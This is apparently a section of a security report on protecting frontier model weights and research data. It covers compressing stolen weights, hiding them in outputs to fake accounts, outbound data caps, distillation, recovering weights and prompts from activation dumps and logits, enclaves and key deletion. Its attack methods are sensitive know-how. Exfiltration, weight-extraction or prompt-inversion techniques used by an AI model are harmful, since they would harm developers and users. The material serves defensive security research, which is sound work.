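Engineers who quantize a model need the result to run quickly. A thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far this can go. Their method has four steps:

1. Split each layer's weights into short groups.
2. Build a codebook of typical groups and replace each group with the number of the closest entry. With 256 entries and groups of eight weights, for example, this takes 8 bits per group, or one bit per weight.
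3. Subtract the approximation from the original and compress what remains in the same way, for one to four rounds in total.
4. After the theft, rebuild the weights and train the model on public data until it recovers.

This method was compared with AQLM, an advanced quantization method for models that must run directly from the compressed file. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25 percent.

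| Model | Bits per weight | Compressed, then retrained (%) | AQLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5% uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5% uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points after being compressed to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained on one billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data. A model with random starting weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the ability came from the stolen weights. Brown and colleagues call this a 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The compressed model also got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its average loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it assigned about a third less probability to the correct next token.

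Results for the larger model were much weaker. It lost 22 points at 1.52 bits. The method beat AQLM by less than one point at 2.26 bits and did no better than AQLM at 3.01 bits. Retraining used only 50 million tokens, so a thief with a larger budget might recover more.

The paper's highest figures, of 100-fold compression and more, have little support. They rest on a measurement for Llama-3-70B, in which the squared error stayed low when the weights were compressed to 0.1 bits each. Brown and colleagues did not fully test that model's abilities. If weights were independent and followed a bell curve, no method could bring the squared error below 2^(−2b) of their variance at b bits each, which is 6 percent at 2 bits but 87 percent at 0.1 bits. Keeping the error low at 0.1 bits would therefore require strong patterns among the weights. Wider models also tend to have smaller weights, which lowers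 the raw error even when the copy is no more faithful.

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take if an intruder on an inference server hid the weights in answers to fake user accounts. The time in days is

T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each user receives per day, N the number of fake accounts, and s the share of the output that can hide data. They assumed 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, up to 200,000 accounts, and at most one hidden bit in ten. If each user receives ten pages of text a day, the accounts carry out 600 MB a day. The full model would take about 6,000 days, and a copy compressed 32-fold would take 188. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to 118 days and under 4.

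With a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, compression raises the attacker's chance of success from 0.2 to 83 percent for text alone. These figures rest on assumptions that favor the attacker. A 32-fold compression leaves half a bit per weight, and the 1.5-billion-weight model lost eight points at around that level. The calculation also assumes that the chance of detection does not rise when the attacker sends more data.

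### Defenses against compression

Making the weights harder to compress had little effect. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model with an added penalty on correlations between rows of weights, so that the rows looked more random. This made the compressed file 3 to 10 percent larger, which would lengthen a 46-day theft to between 48 and 51 days.

The researchers also tried changing the weights at regular intervals. Some weight matrices can be rotated in matching pairs without altering the model's answers, so pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. The singular value decomposition, which was also used to recover base models from fine-tunes, undoes most of the rotation. In a test on one layer, the researchers then restored useful weights with a few dozen training steps. Restoring a whole model at once was much harder, but an attacker could work layer by layer. Adding noise raised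 the attacker's error by almost half but lowered the MMLU score by 6 percent, and the researchers expect a skilled attacker could filter out the noise.

The forensic watermark, which identifies a file after it is stolen, was the most successful defense. The developer hides a 128-bit message that records the time and the server in tiny changes to many randomly chosen weights of one layer. Anyone who knows which weights were changed can recover the message by adding up the changes. Marking a layer took 0.1 seconds on one GPU. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the whole message.

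That test was mild compared with the theft the paper describes, in which the thief replaces every weight with a codebook approximation and then retrains the model on up to a billion tokens. The researchers did not test deliberate removal either. The error-correcting code has 64 check bits and can fix about seven wrong bits in 511, which leaves little margin for heavier damage. A watermark is still easy enough to put in every copy. If each file carries a different message and the registry records it, an investigator can tell whether a leaked model came from the evaluation cluster, a build server or a customer.

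### What an outbound cap can protect

A limit on outgoing data works whatever method the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB has left a datacenter, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB. How much protection this gives depends on the size of the smallest useful copy. The table assumes a cap of 1 megabit per second, or 10.8 GB a day, and a thief who takes over the whole connection. Its last column uses RAND's SL5 benchmark of 50 GB a month.

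| Copy | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Time at 50 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 185 days | 40 months |
| Same model at 4 bits | 500 GB | 46 days | 10 months |
| Same model at 2.5 bits | 313 GB | 29 days | 6 months |
| Same model at 1.15 bits, needs retraining | 144 GB | 13 days | 3 months |
| Distilled model, 20 billion weights at 4 bits | 10 GB | 22 hours | 6 days |

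A developer that based the 1-megabit cap on the size of the 2 TB file would expect to have six months to notice a theft, but it might have only one month. It would have less than a day to notice the theft of the distilled model.

The draft SL5 standard's cap on the Weight Enclave rests on the assumption that models are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and Thiergart and colleagues call for alternative controls where this is false. Two numbers show whether it is false. If legitimate work sends out L bytes a day, the cap cannot be lower than L. A thief who takes over the connection then needs at most M/L days to move a copy of M bytes, so a developer that wants at least D days of protection needs

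M > D × L.

Take three cases, with ten pages of text, or 30 KB, per person per day:

- An internal service for 10,000 staff sends out 300 MB a day. The 2.5-bit copy would take almost three years to steal, but the distilled model only 33 days.
- A company runs 100,000 AI agents outside the enclave, and the model inside writes one million tokens a day for each. At 4 bytes a token, that is 400 GB a day, and the 2.5-bit copy could leave in 19 hours.
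- A public service with 100 million daily users sends out 3 TB a day. The 4-bit copy could leave in four hours.

The cap therefore works for a large model with a limited number of users, but fails for small models and for any model that produces text at very large scale. Thiergart and colleagues suggest cutting the legitimate traffic by, for example, removing the model's reasoning from answers before sending them, or sending out only a plan that less capable models then carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text, which shrinks far more than weights do, and setting stricter limits for more capable models. The most capable models would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full replies.

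Even these measures may not protect the distilled model. To keep a 10 GB file from being copied out within a year, the developer would have to limit its enclave's output to 27 MB a day, or ten pages each for about 900 people. A small model that needs full protection should have its own enclave with its own low cap, because a cap set for the larger model would be too high to protect it. If its work needs more output than that, the developer has to rely on TEEs, reviewed code and a short list of people with access.

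### What a distilled model inherits

In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities for each next token, the student can learn from those as well as from the chosen words. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities:

Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student).

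The sum runs over every possible next token and is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the teacher gives 90 percent probability to Canberra and 8 percent to Sydney, the student learns both the right answer and the most likely wrong one. It therefore learns more from each prompt than it would from the text alone.

The student contains none of the teacher's weights, because the training program reads only the teacher's outputs. A model with 20 billion weights is too small to hold a trillion others, and nobody can recover the teacher from the student by subtraction, the way Horwitz and colleagues recovered base models from merged fine-tunes. Some developers, however, make the student by cutting layers or weights out of the teacher and training what remains. Such a student holds some of the teacher's weights and should keep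 the teacher's label, so the registry should record which weights a student started from.

The student inherits the teacher's abilities, mainly on the kinds of prompts it trained on. If those include no harmful requests, the student gets no examples of the teacher refusing them, and it may answer them. In April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said that models foreign companies distill from US ones appear to match them at a fraction of the cost, and that distillation can strip out safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Brown and colleagues, however, note that students trained only on a teacher's answers usually fall well short of it. An internal team can use the teacher's probabilities and ask unlimited questions, so its students are probably closer to the teacher than an outsider's would be.

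The saved answers also need protection. One million answers of 2,000 tokens each take up about 8 GB, which a thief could copy over the 1-megabit connection in 18 hours. The thief could then use them to train a larger student than the developer did. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs usable for distillation among the assets to protect. The answers should keep the teacher's label even if the developer releases the student. File encryption cannot stop people from collecting answers through a public interface. Six Chinese companies did this on a large scale, according to a September 2026 warning from US agencies reported by MeriTalk.

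### Testing whether a student needs the teacher's protection

A student's size and training method don't settle its label, so the developer has to test it. These steps would give a usable answer:

1. List the abilities that earned the teacher its label, such as finding and exploiting software flaws.
2. Prepare the student as a thief would. Fine-tune it to stop refusing, give it tools, and allow repeated attempts.
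3. Run the same tests on the student, the teacher, the model the student started from, and the best model that anyone can download.
4. Compare the student with the threshold that made the teacher a covered model.

A student that reaches the threshold needs the teacher's label. If it falls short but clearly beats every downloadable model, a thief would still gain something, so the developer should keep the file encrypted and limit who can read it. If it does no better than downloadable models, stealing it adds no danger, and ordinary protection for commercial files is enough. Comparing the student's score with the starting model's shows how much of the ability came from the teacher. If the student gained little, the developer can probably apply the same decision to similar students without repeating every test.

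Small tests don't provide enough evidence to lower a student's label. If two equally capable models average about 70 percent, chance will often put their scores six or seven points apart on a 100-question test. Detecting a real gap of three points takes roughly 1,900 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones. The developer should lower a student's label only if its score is below the threshold by more than the margin of error, and should repeat the test whenever it trains the student further on the teacher's answers.

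A student model that reaches the threshold is harder to protect than its teacher, because the outbound cap does little to stop the theft of a 10 GB file. The developer can reduce the risk before training by leaving the dangerous subject out of the prompts given to the teacher. For example, a student that writes customer-service replies does not need the teacher's answers about malware. It may still have learned something about malware in its own pretraining, so it needs the same tests.

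## Protecting activations and logs while researchers keep working

Researchers make activation dumps and logs so they can read them, which makes these files harder to lock away than weights. A program can use a checkpoint without anyone seeing its contents, but a person who wants to know why a model gave a false answer has to look at some of the recorded data. The developer has to decide what people need to see and keep the rest in protected memory.

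### Why researchers save activations, and how large the dumps are

Most large activation dumps come from interpretability research. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of the patterns match ideas that people recognize. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public set of such tools, includes a pattern that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

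Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of data. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes training one on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. Goodfire recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 TB after compression. An eight-GPU server recorded 14,000 tokens a second, so ten servers could finish in six hours.

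If the one-trillion-weight example model has layers 16,384 values wide, each token produces 33 KB of activations per layer at 2 bytes per value. For a billion tokens, one layer's activations would take up 33 TB, about sixteen times the 2 TB of weights, and eighty layers' would take up 2.6 PB. Google DeepMind stored about 110 PB of data to produce Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. That is about two million times the size of the largest Gemma 3 model, which takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight.

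Engineers also save activations to debug a model. If a new version of the serving software gives worse answers than the old one, they can compare the two versions' activations layer by layer to find where they begin to differ. Safety teams monitor activations from deep layers, which can reveal factual errors, jailbreaks and backdoors. A monitor can discard the values as soon as it has read them, but its developers need saved examples, and the best ones may come from real users' conversations.

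Goodfire's software copies the activations to a buffer on the GPU and then to the processor's memory, where another program compresses them and writes them to disk. Unless the job runs in a TEE, an administrator of the host can read the activations in the processor's memory. Encryption should not slow this process much, because at Goodfire's speed one layer of the example model would produce 0.46 GB a second, less than 5 percent of the rate that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies from one GPU.

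What a thief learns depends on where in the network the values come from:

| Saved data | What it reveals about the model | What it reveals about the text |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from one point | The layer's width, and examples for training an imitation | Often the whole prompt |
| Inputs and outputs of one linear layer | That layer's exact weights | Often the whole prompt |
| Gradients of chosen values | Weights, one column at a time | Sometimes the training text |
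| Output scores (logits) | The model's width, and part of its last layer | Short prompts and some hidden instructions |
| Crash dump | Possibly every weight in memory | Requests in progress |
| Profiler trace | The number, size and order of operations | Usually only the length |
| Reasoning log | Material for distillation, and research ideas | The whole conversation |

### When a dump gives away the weights

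Most of a language model's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix W. Write the inputs for n tokens as the rows of a matrix X with d_in columns, and the outputs as the rows of Y. Then

Y = XW.

Someone who has both X and Y knows everything in this equation except W. If d_in of the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, only one W fits:

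W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

Suppose a layer with weight matrix W has two inputs and two outputs. The input (1, 0) gives the output (1, 2), which is the first row of W. The input (1, 1) gives (4, 1), which is the sum of both rows, so the second row is (3, −1). A thief who had seen only the input (1, 1) and its output could not tell W from a matrix with the rows (4, 1) and (0, 0).

Recovering the weights of a linear layer 16,384 wide from its inputs and outputs takes at least 16,384 tokens, or about 20 pages of text. The inputs and outputs for that many tokens take up 1.1 GB, twice the size of the layer itself. Recording both sides of every linear layer in the example model would produce about 4 TB of data, enough to rebuild all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model would require more text, because each token passes through only some of its layers.

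Real activations contain small rounding errors, which a thief can reduce by using more tokens. The layer's inputs may also never point in some directions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 Small effectively uses only 757 of the 768 dimensions that feed its last layer. A thief couldn't recover how the layer treats the unused directions, but the model never uses that part.

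A dump from one point in the network does not fix any weights. Suppose a thief has Y but not X. For any invertible matrix G,

Y = XW = (XG)(G⁻¹W),

so the inputs XG and the weights G⁻¹W explain the data just as well as the real ones. Goodfire's dump was of this kind. It recorded the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, after a single layer.

Saving the residual stream both before and after a layer is riskier. The layer contains non-linear steps, so no simple formula gives its weights, but a thief could train a replacement layer to produce the saved outputs from the saved inputs. Xie and colleagues copied adapters from hidden representations in a similar way.

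Gradients reveal a model's weights faster than activations do. The gradient of one output of a linear layer with respect to the layer's input is exactly one column of the weight matrix W. An engineer who can request the gradient of any value can therefore read out a layer with 16,384 outputs in 16,384 requests, without solving any equations. Interpretability research uses gradients constantly, so a developer can't just ban them. The approved program should use them inside the enclave and return only summaries.

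### What output scores reveal

Output scores come from a single point but reveal more, because a model's last layer expands a few thousand hidden values into one score for each token in a vocabulary that may have 100,000 tokens. If there are h hidden values, every list of scores is a combination of the same h lists, so at most h lists can be independent. An attacker who collects scores for more than h prompts can find h, the model's width, by counting the independent lists. The calculation, a singular value decomposition, also gives the last layer's weights, up to an unknown h × h matrix like the G above.

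Commercial services didn't return complete scores. OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only the five likeliest tokens, but it let users add a bias to chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues biased four tokens at a time until they appeared in the top five beside a reference token, then calculated their scores relative to it. They extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, they spent about $200 to find the width, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000. They did not extract it, to protect the weights.

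OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defense Carlini and colleagues suggest is to refuse any request for probabilities that also biases tokens, because the attack is ten times cheaper when a request can do both. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the example model's last layer would have 1.6 billion weights, 0.16 percent of the total.

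The risk is different inside a company because staff who save logits for debugging already have complete scores. Saved logits should therefore have the same label as the model, as should the saved answers used in distillation. If a dump also includes the hidden values that enter the last layer, that layer's weights can be computed directly and without ambiguity.

### Recovering the text behind a dump

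Activations also contain the text that produced them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that for almost all possible weights, two different prompts never give the same hidden state at the last token. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each model they tested and found no matching hidden states.

Their program, SIPIT, turns the saved states back into words. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the program can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the saved state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates at random took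 65 minutes.

SIPIT takes longer on larger models. Recovering a 10-token prompt from a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B took about nine minutes, so a 2,000-token conversation would take roughly 30 hours on one GPU at the same speed. SIPIT also needs the model's weights and the saved states for every position at one layer. A thief who has only the saved states can't use SIPIT, but an employee who can run the model may be able to.

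Other attacks work without the weights. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program trained to translate activations into text, using examples the attacker had run through the model. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, it scored 81.6 out of 100 for matching tokens. A different method, which uses the weights, scored 86.88 on a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, using only the middle layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Dong and colleagues name safety auditors as possible attackers, because auditors may receive activations and can store them.

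Obscuring or deleting the exact values in an activation dump does not make it safe. Dong and colleagues tried rounding, randomly dropping values, adding noise to the inputs, and differential privacy. None stopped the attack that works without weights without badly damaging the model's usefulness. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes an attacker who sees only whether certain neurons are on or off, and can still recover tokens if they have a copy of the weights for comparison.

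The key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, has the same weakness. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) summarizes work by Luo and colleagues, who rebuilt users' input directly from cached values. Their defense scrambles the cache with a reversible matrix, which reduced the recovered text to noise with almost no loss of accuracy. This works for a cache because only the model has to read it, but a research dump scrambled this way would be useless to anyone without the matrix.

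Output scores reveal text less reliably. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) used a model's weights to recover prompts of up to 17 tokens from its logits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) used probabilities from several successive tokens to recover hidden prompts, which in one test raised the share of exact recoveries from 17 to 60 percent.

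An activation dump should therefore take the stricter of the model's label and the text's label. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties apply to hidden states and prompts. If a customer asks a developer to delete a conversation, the developer has to delete its activations too, so the registry needs to link the two. Using public text avoids most of this work and is often good enough for training a sparse autoencoder.

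### Crash dumps, profiler traces and reasoning logs

Many leaks come from files that people don't think of as copies of a model. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a set of tools for testing the privacy of language model systems, groups captures, logs, checkpoints, crash dumps and backups together as places an attacker can look. It also tests for data left in GPU memory after a program has finished using it.

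Engineers rarely need a full crash dump, which can contain weights, prompts and keys. A small handler inside the TEE can report the error type, function and line number without including any variable values. If engineers need more, the handler can encrypt the full dump with a key available only to an approved debugging program, and the storage system can delete the dump after a week.

Profiler traces list each operation with its size and duration. They show how many layers a model has, how wide the layers are and how the developer spreads the work over its GPUs, even though they contain no weights. Engineers have to do detailed profiling on unprotected machines, so the stand-in model they use there should not share the real model's secret design.

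These details are valuable to a rival. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that better methods increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year. They note that such insights are compact and easy to pass on. A cap on outgoing data does little to protect them, because one trace of a few megabytes can show the whole design.

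Reasoning logs record the text a model writes before its answer. They are good training data for a student model and may contain long quotations from the user's documents. When the model is doing AI research for the developer, the log also records its research ideas, both failed and successful. Thiergart and colleagues expect a company close to automating its AI research to be a main user of SL5 protection, so these logs will matter more as the models improve.

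Safety teams need the logs to check for misconduct by the model. An automated monitor inside the enclave can read all the logs and pass on only the few passages it flags. A person then reads those passages in a viewer that does not allow copying. The team should also read a random sample of unflagged passages to find out what the monitor misses.

### Doing research without plaintext access

Public research services for open models already keep the model in one place and send the experiment to it. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes one. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and the NNsight software records it as a list of operations on the model's internal values. A server that holds the model runs these operations and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. Saving a linear layer's inputs and outputs does no harm here because the models are public, but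 a developer with a secret model has to limit what researchers can save.

The sequence below is one way to do this for the example model:

1. The researcher writes and debugs the analysis outside the enclave, on an open model of similar design.
2. Two reviewers read the code. A build service compiles and signs it.
3. The program starts in a TEE inside the enclave and, after attestation, gets the keys to the model and the text.
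4. The program runs the model. It encrypts any activations it must save with a key that only approved analysis programs can get, and registers the files.
5. The analysis runs on the same machines. For example, it trains a sparse autoencoder and then deletes the activations.
6. A filter compares each result with the type the job declared, such as a chart, an average or a short passage of text. It rejects anything else and counts the bytes against the researcher's allowance.
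7. The system records the job, the code and the result in a log that shows any later change.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues similarly recommend placing systems that handle a lot of data inside the Weight Enclave, so that the data never crosses its boundary, and combining results before they leave. They also want developers to watch for data hidden in legitimate output.

The sparse autoencoder should stay in the enclave as well. One with a million patterns for the example model would contain 33 billion numbers and be 66 GB in size, more than could leave in a month under RAND's SL5 benchmark. A linear probe, which tests for a single concept by weighting the 16,384 values of one layer, is only 33 KB.

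An allowance of 10 MB a day is enough for hundreds of charts or about 3,000 pages of text. Over a year of 250 working days, a dishonest researcher could take out 2.5 GB, the size of fewer than five of the example model's roughly 3,700 layers. One hundred researchers would together send out about 1 GB a day, or 30 GB in a month if they worked every day.

The filter should also count how many tokens' worth of each layer's raw values it lets out. Someone with a layer's inputs and outputs for k tokens learns how the layer acts on at most k directions. If the limit is 1,000 tokens per layer for all researchers together, a leak covers at most about 6 percent of the directions in a layer 16,384 wide. Those could be the directions that matter most, so this limit only supplements code review.

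Step 2 is still necessary with NNsight, even though the program that runs its list of operations never changes. NNsight supports all 217 of the basic operations in PyTorch, a common machine learning library, and a researcher who can combine them freely is in effect coding interactively. As with fine-tuning jobs, it is safer to offer approved templates, such as "train a probe on this layer with these labels". Security then depends on the people who write and review the approved code.

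Researchers who need to run new code immediately can use a less sensitive model. The draft standard lets staff prototype quickly in the wider SL5 network, outside the Weight Enclave, and lets AI models run their own experiments there in confined environments.

### Emergency access

Sometimes a person has to work directly on a machine that holds the weights, for example when a fault appears only at full scale and no signed tool can find it. Without a planned procedure, staff under pressure will improvise their own access and may forget to remove it afterwards.

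Two people should approve each emergency session. Thiergart and colleagues want at least one of the two people who authorize an operation on weights to be a custodian with the highest level of vetting, and the same rule makes sense here. The key service opens access to one named machine for a fixed time, say two hours, then closes it automatically. The system records every command and everything on the screen. Afterwards, the machine restarts from a clean copy of its software, and the developer replaces any keys the session exposed.

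SL5 bans interactive coding, which rules out even this, so an emergency session in the Weight Enclave could offer only diagnostic tools that reviewers had signed beforehand. Anyone judging a company's procedure should ask how often staff use it. Two sessions a year would fit real emergencies, but if staff need it twice a week, that suggests the normal route doesn't work.

### Whether interpretability fits the strictest rules

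Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether interpretability work can run under their checks on GPU programs. To stop the composition attacks described earlier, they suggest either firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order or a few large, fused programs that reviewers have checked.

Interpretability research conflicts with both. Researchers want to interrupt the model between two operations to copy or change a value, and each new experiment may interrupt it at a different point. A fused program can't be interrupted between the operations it combines.

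Tests of a confidential system show a milder version of the same conflict. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on Tinfoil's platform. The tests included running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs with an open-source tool that copies out activations as each layer runs. Confidential mode slowed this work by 33 to 38 percent, compared with about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary serving.

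The difference comes from how the processor directs the GPU. Serving software normally records the whole sequence of operations for one token and replays it with a single instruction. The interpretability tool can't work during a replay, so the processor has to send each operation separately, and in confidential mode every exchange crosses an encrypted link. In one set of timings without confidential mode, a job took 0.445 seconds with the replay and 1.567 seconds with the tool attached. Confidential mode raised the time with the tool to 2.168 seconds, so the tool added more time than the encryption did. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of the lost time by replaying every layer except the ones under study, but they have not tried this yet.

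A developer could build fixed capture points into the approved program, for example one after every layer, and let researchers switch them on and off, so that the order of operations stays the same across experiments. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar standard interface for outside evaluators, which would expose internal signals but not the weights, with controls on what leaves. According to the paper, the confidential hardware is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested. Fixed capture points would work well for probes and sparse autoencoders, but would be less useful to a researcher who wants to investigate part of an attention step without a capture point.

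### The cost to research and safety work

Researchers probably lose more time waiting for people than to slower computing. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system in which outside testers and a model's owner keep their material secret from each other. It concludes that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than hardware overhead. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that gives some support to this conclusion. Each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation ran in under two hours once the model and the questions were in place. The trial used GPT-2 as a stand-in, so it provides little evidence about the computing a frontier model would need.

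Review delays matter most for exploratory work. A researcher who tries 20 small variations in a day, each after seeing the last result, would manage only two if each had to wait four hours for review. With templates, most of the 20 could run immediately, and only new kinds of analysis would wait.

Researchers seem willing to work remotely if the tools are good. *eDIF* (2025) reports a trial of a European service based on NNsight, and all the participants wanted to keep their access. They complained of limited bandwidth and of having no built-in way to train sparse autoencoders on the server. A developer that keeps activations in an enclave must therefore provide a way to train sparse autoencoders inside it. The trial is weak evidence about a locked-down system, since participants mostly used small public models and nobody was reviewing their code.

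After the Mistral leak, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that auditors study models in secure rooms like those that intelligence agencies use. The rooms would limit what auditors can take out instead of which code they can run. Visitors would hand over their phones, guards would control the door, and staff would search for hidden devices. Auditors could then work as they like, including with gradients, which Volkov and colleagues consider almost indispensable for interpretability. A cheaper version would give each auditor a portless laptop that connects only to the company's research system.

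A secure room suits interactive work better than signed code does, and it protects weights well because nobody can memorize a terabyte of them. It protects research ideas less well, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say these can leak through conversation or a visible screen. Volkov and colleagues ask whether working in such a room would reduce productivity by 20 percent, a factor of two or a factor of ten. Nobody appears to have published a measurement since. A developer could measure the effect by giving two similar teams the same project and having one of them work in the room.

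Slow access approvals also delay safety work. Interpretability is one of the few ways to find a flaw that a model's answers don't show, and a team that waits weeks for approval may not find it until after release. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. A developer can follow this advice by having reviewers handle requests for safety investigations first and publishing how long those requests wait.

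Enclaves may give outside researchers more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion, and fear of theft is a large part of the reason. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind let two outside organizations test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in GPU enclaves. The testers never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw their prompts. That evaluation used only prompts and responses, a much easier case than activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a remaining gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that developers have put in place.

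For covered models, the restrictions seem justified, because a single careless dump can expose the weights that the other controls protect. For smaller models, a secure room or a locked-down laptop is probably enough, and researchers can keep working interactively. A developer should introduce the templates and the on-site training tools before it bans downloads. Otherwise, researchers will ask for exceptions to finish work already under way, and those exceptions may remain in place longer than the ban.

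## Storing, sharing and deleting older copies

Most of the copies described so far are made for a temporary task, such as a training run or an experiment. The files often remain afterwards in archives that few people look at, or on machines that belong to someone else. A developer has to decide which copies to keep and make sure the rest are fully deleted.

### Backups that stay readable

RAND's controls include regular backups of the weights, kept in secure locations. With attestation-gated key release, the developer can put the encrypted file and its wrapped data key in ordinary backup storage, because neither is readable alone. Restoring the model also requires a working key service and an approved program that can read the file. The developer should therefore back up the key service too, and keep that backup away from the staff who manage the files.

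The most common mistake is to overlook backups made before the protection began. If a developer starts encrypting its checkpoints in June, the new policy doesn't protect the nightly backups made before then, which are either in plaintext or encrypted under a key that backup administrators can use. Snapshots of whole disks are especially easy to miss, because their names don't mention a model. The developer has to search the backup catalogue for everything made before the change, then either destroy each copy or encrypt it again inside a TEE and destroy the original.

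Replacing a wrapping key does not protect older backups. The key service encrypts each data key again under the new wrapping key, but last month's backup still holds the data key encrypted under the old one. Anyone who kept the old wrapping key can open that backup. If a thief may have the data key itself, the developer has to encrypt the whole file again with a new data key.

Old programs also cause problems. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), an industry guidance document, recommends that a policy accept both the old and new versions of a program during an upgrade, then drop the old one once the rollout succeeds. Engineers may resist dropping the old version because only it can read the old backups. Converting those backups to the current format is safer than continuing to accept the old program.

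Restoring a backup of the policy can also put a retired program back on the approved list. Most security frameworks that prevent rollbacks block every return to an earlier state, including legitimate recovery from corruption or a bad configuration. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Rebound that allows the rollbacks a policy authorizes and blocks the rest. A developer without such a system can have two people check the restored list against a separate current copy before the key service answers any requests.

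### Deleting a copy by destroying its key

Destroying the key to an encrypted checkpoint makes the file unreadable in a fraction of a second, whatever its size. This also works on copies the developer cannot find, if they are encrypted with the same key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this cryptographic erase. Its current guidance, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a 2014 edition in September 2025.

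Overwriting is slower and can miss data. In an example from the July 2025 draft of the guidance, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, but the user can reach only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold a quarter of a 4-bit copy of the one-trillion-weight example model. Chandramouli and Hibbard write in the draft that destroying the key may be the only option for cloud storage, where customers cannot reach the drives at all.

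They also require the owner to have encrypted all the data before it reached the drive, and to destroy every copy of the key. They advise against the method if someone turned encryption on later, or if nobody knows when it began. They also advise against it when a key is backed up or escrowed outside the drive, such as in a key service, unless the organization is confident about how and where that key was stored. According to NIST, the final version clarifies when such keys may be acceptable. The developer should still be able to account for every copy of the key.

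A checkpoint can remain readable after its key is gone for several reasons:

- Other files hold the same weights. In the earlier sample registry, destroying K1 makes checkpoint C-2160 unreadable but leaves the evaluation copy E-432 under K2 and the 4-bit copy Q-7 under K3.
- A running machine still has the data key. On Amazon's cloud, a server's hardware keeps the plaintext data key for as long as an encrypted disk is attached. In AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, disabling the master key has no immediate effect on such a disk. AWS notes elsewhere that an attached disk can go on working from the stored key without contacting the key service.
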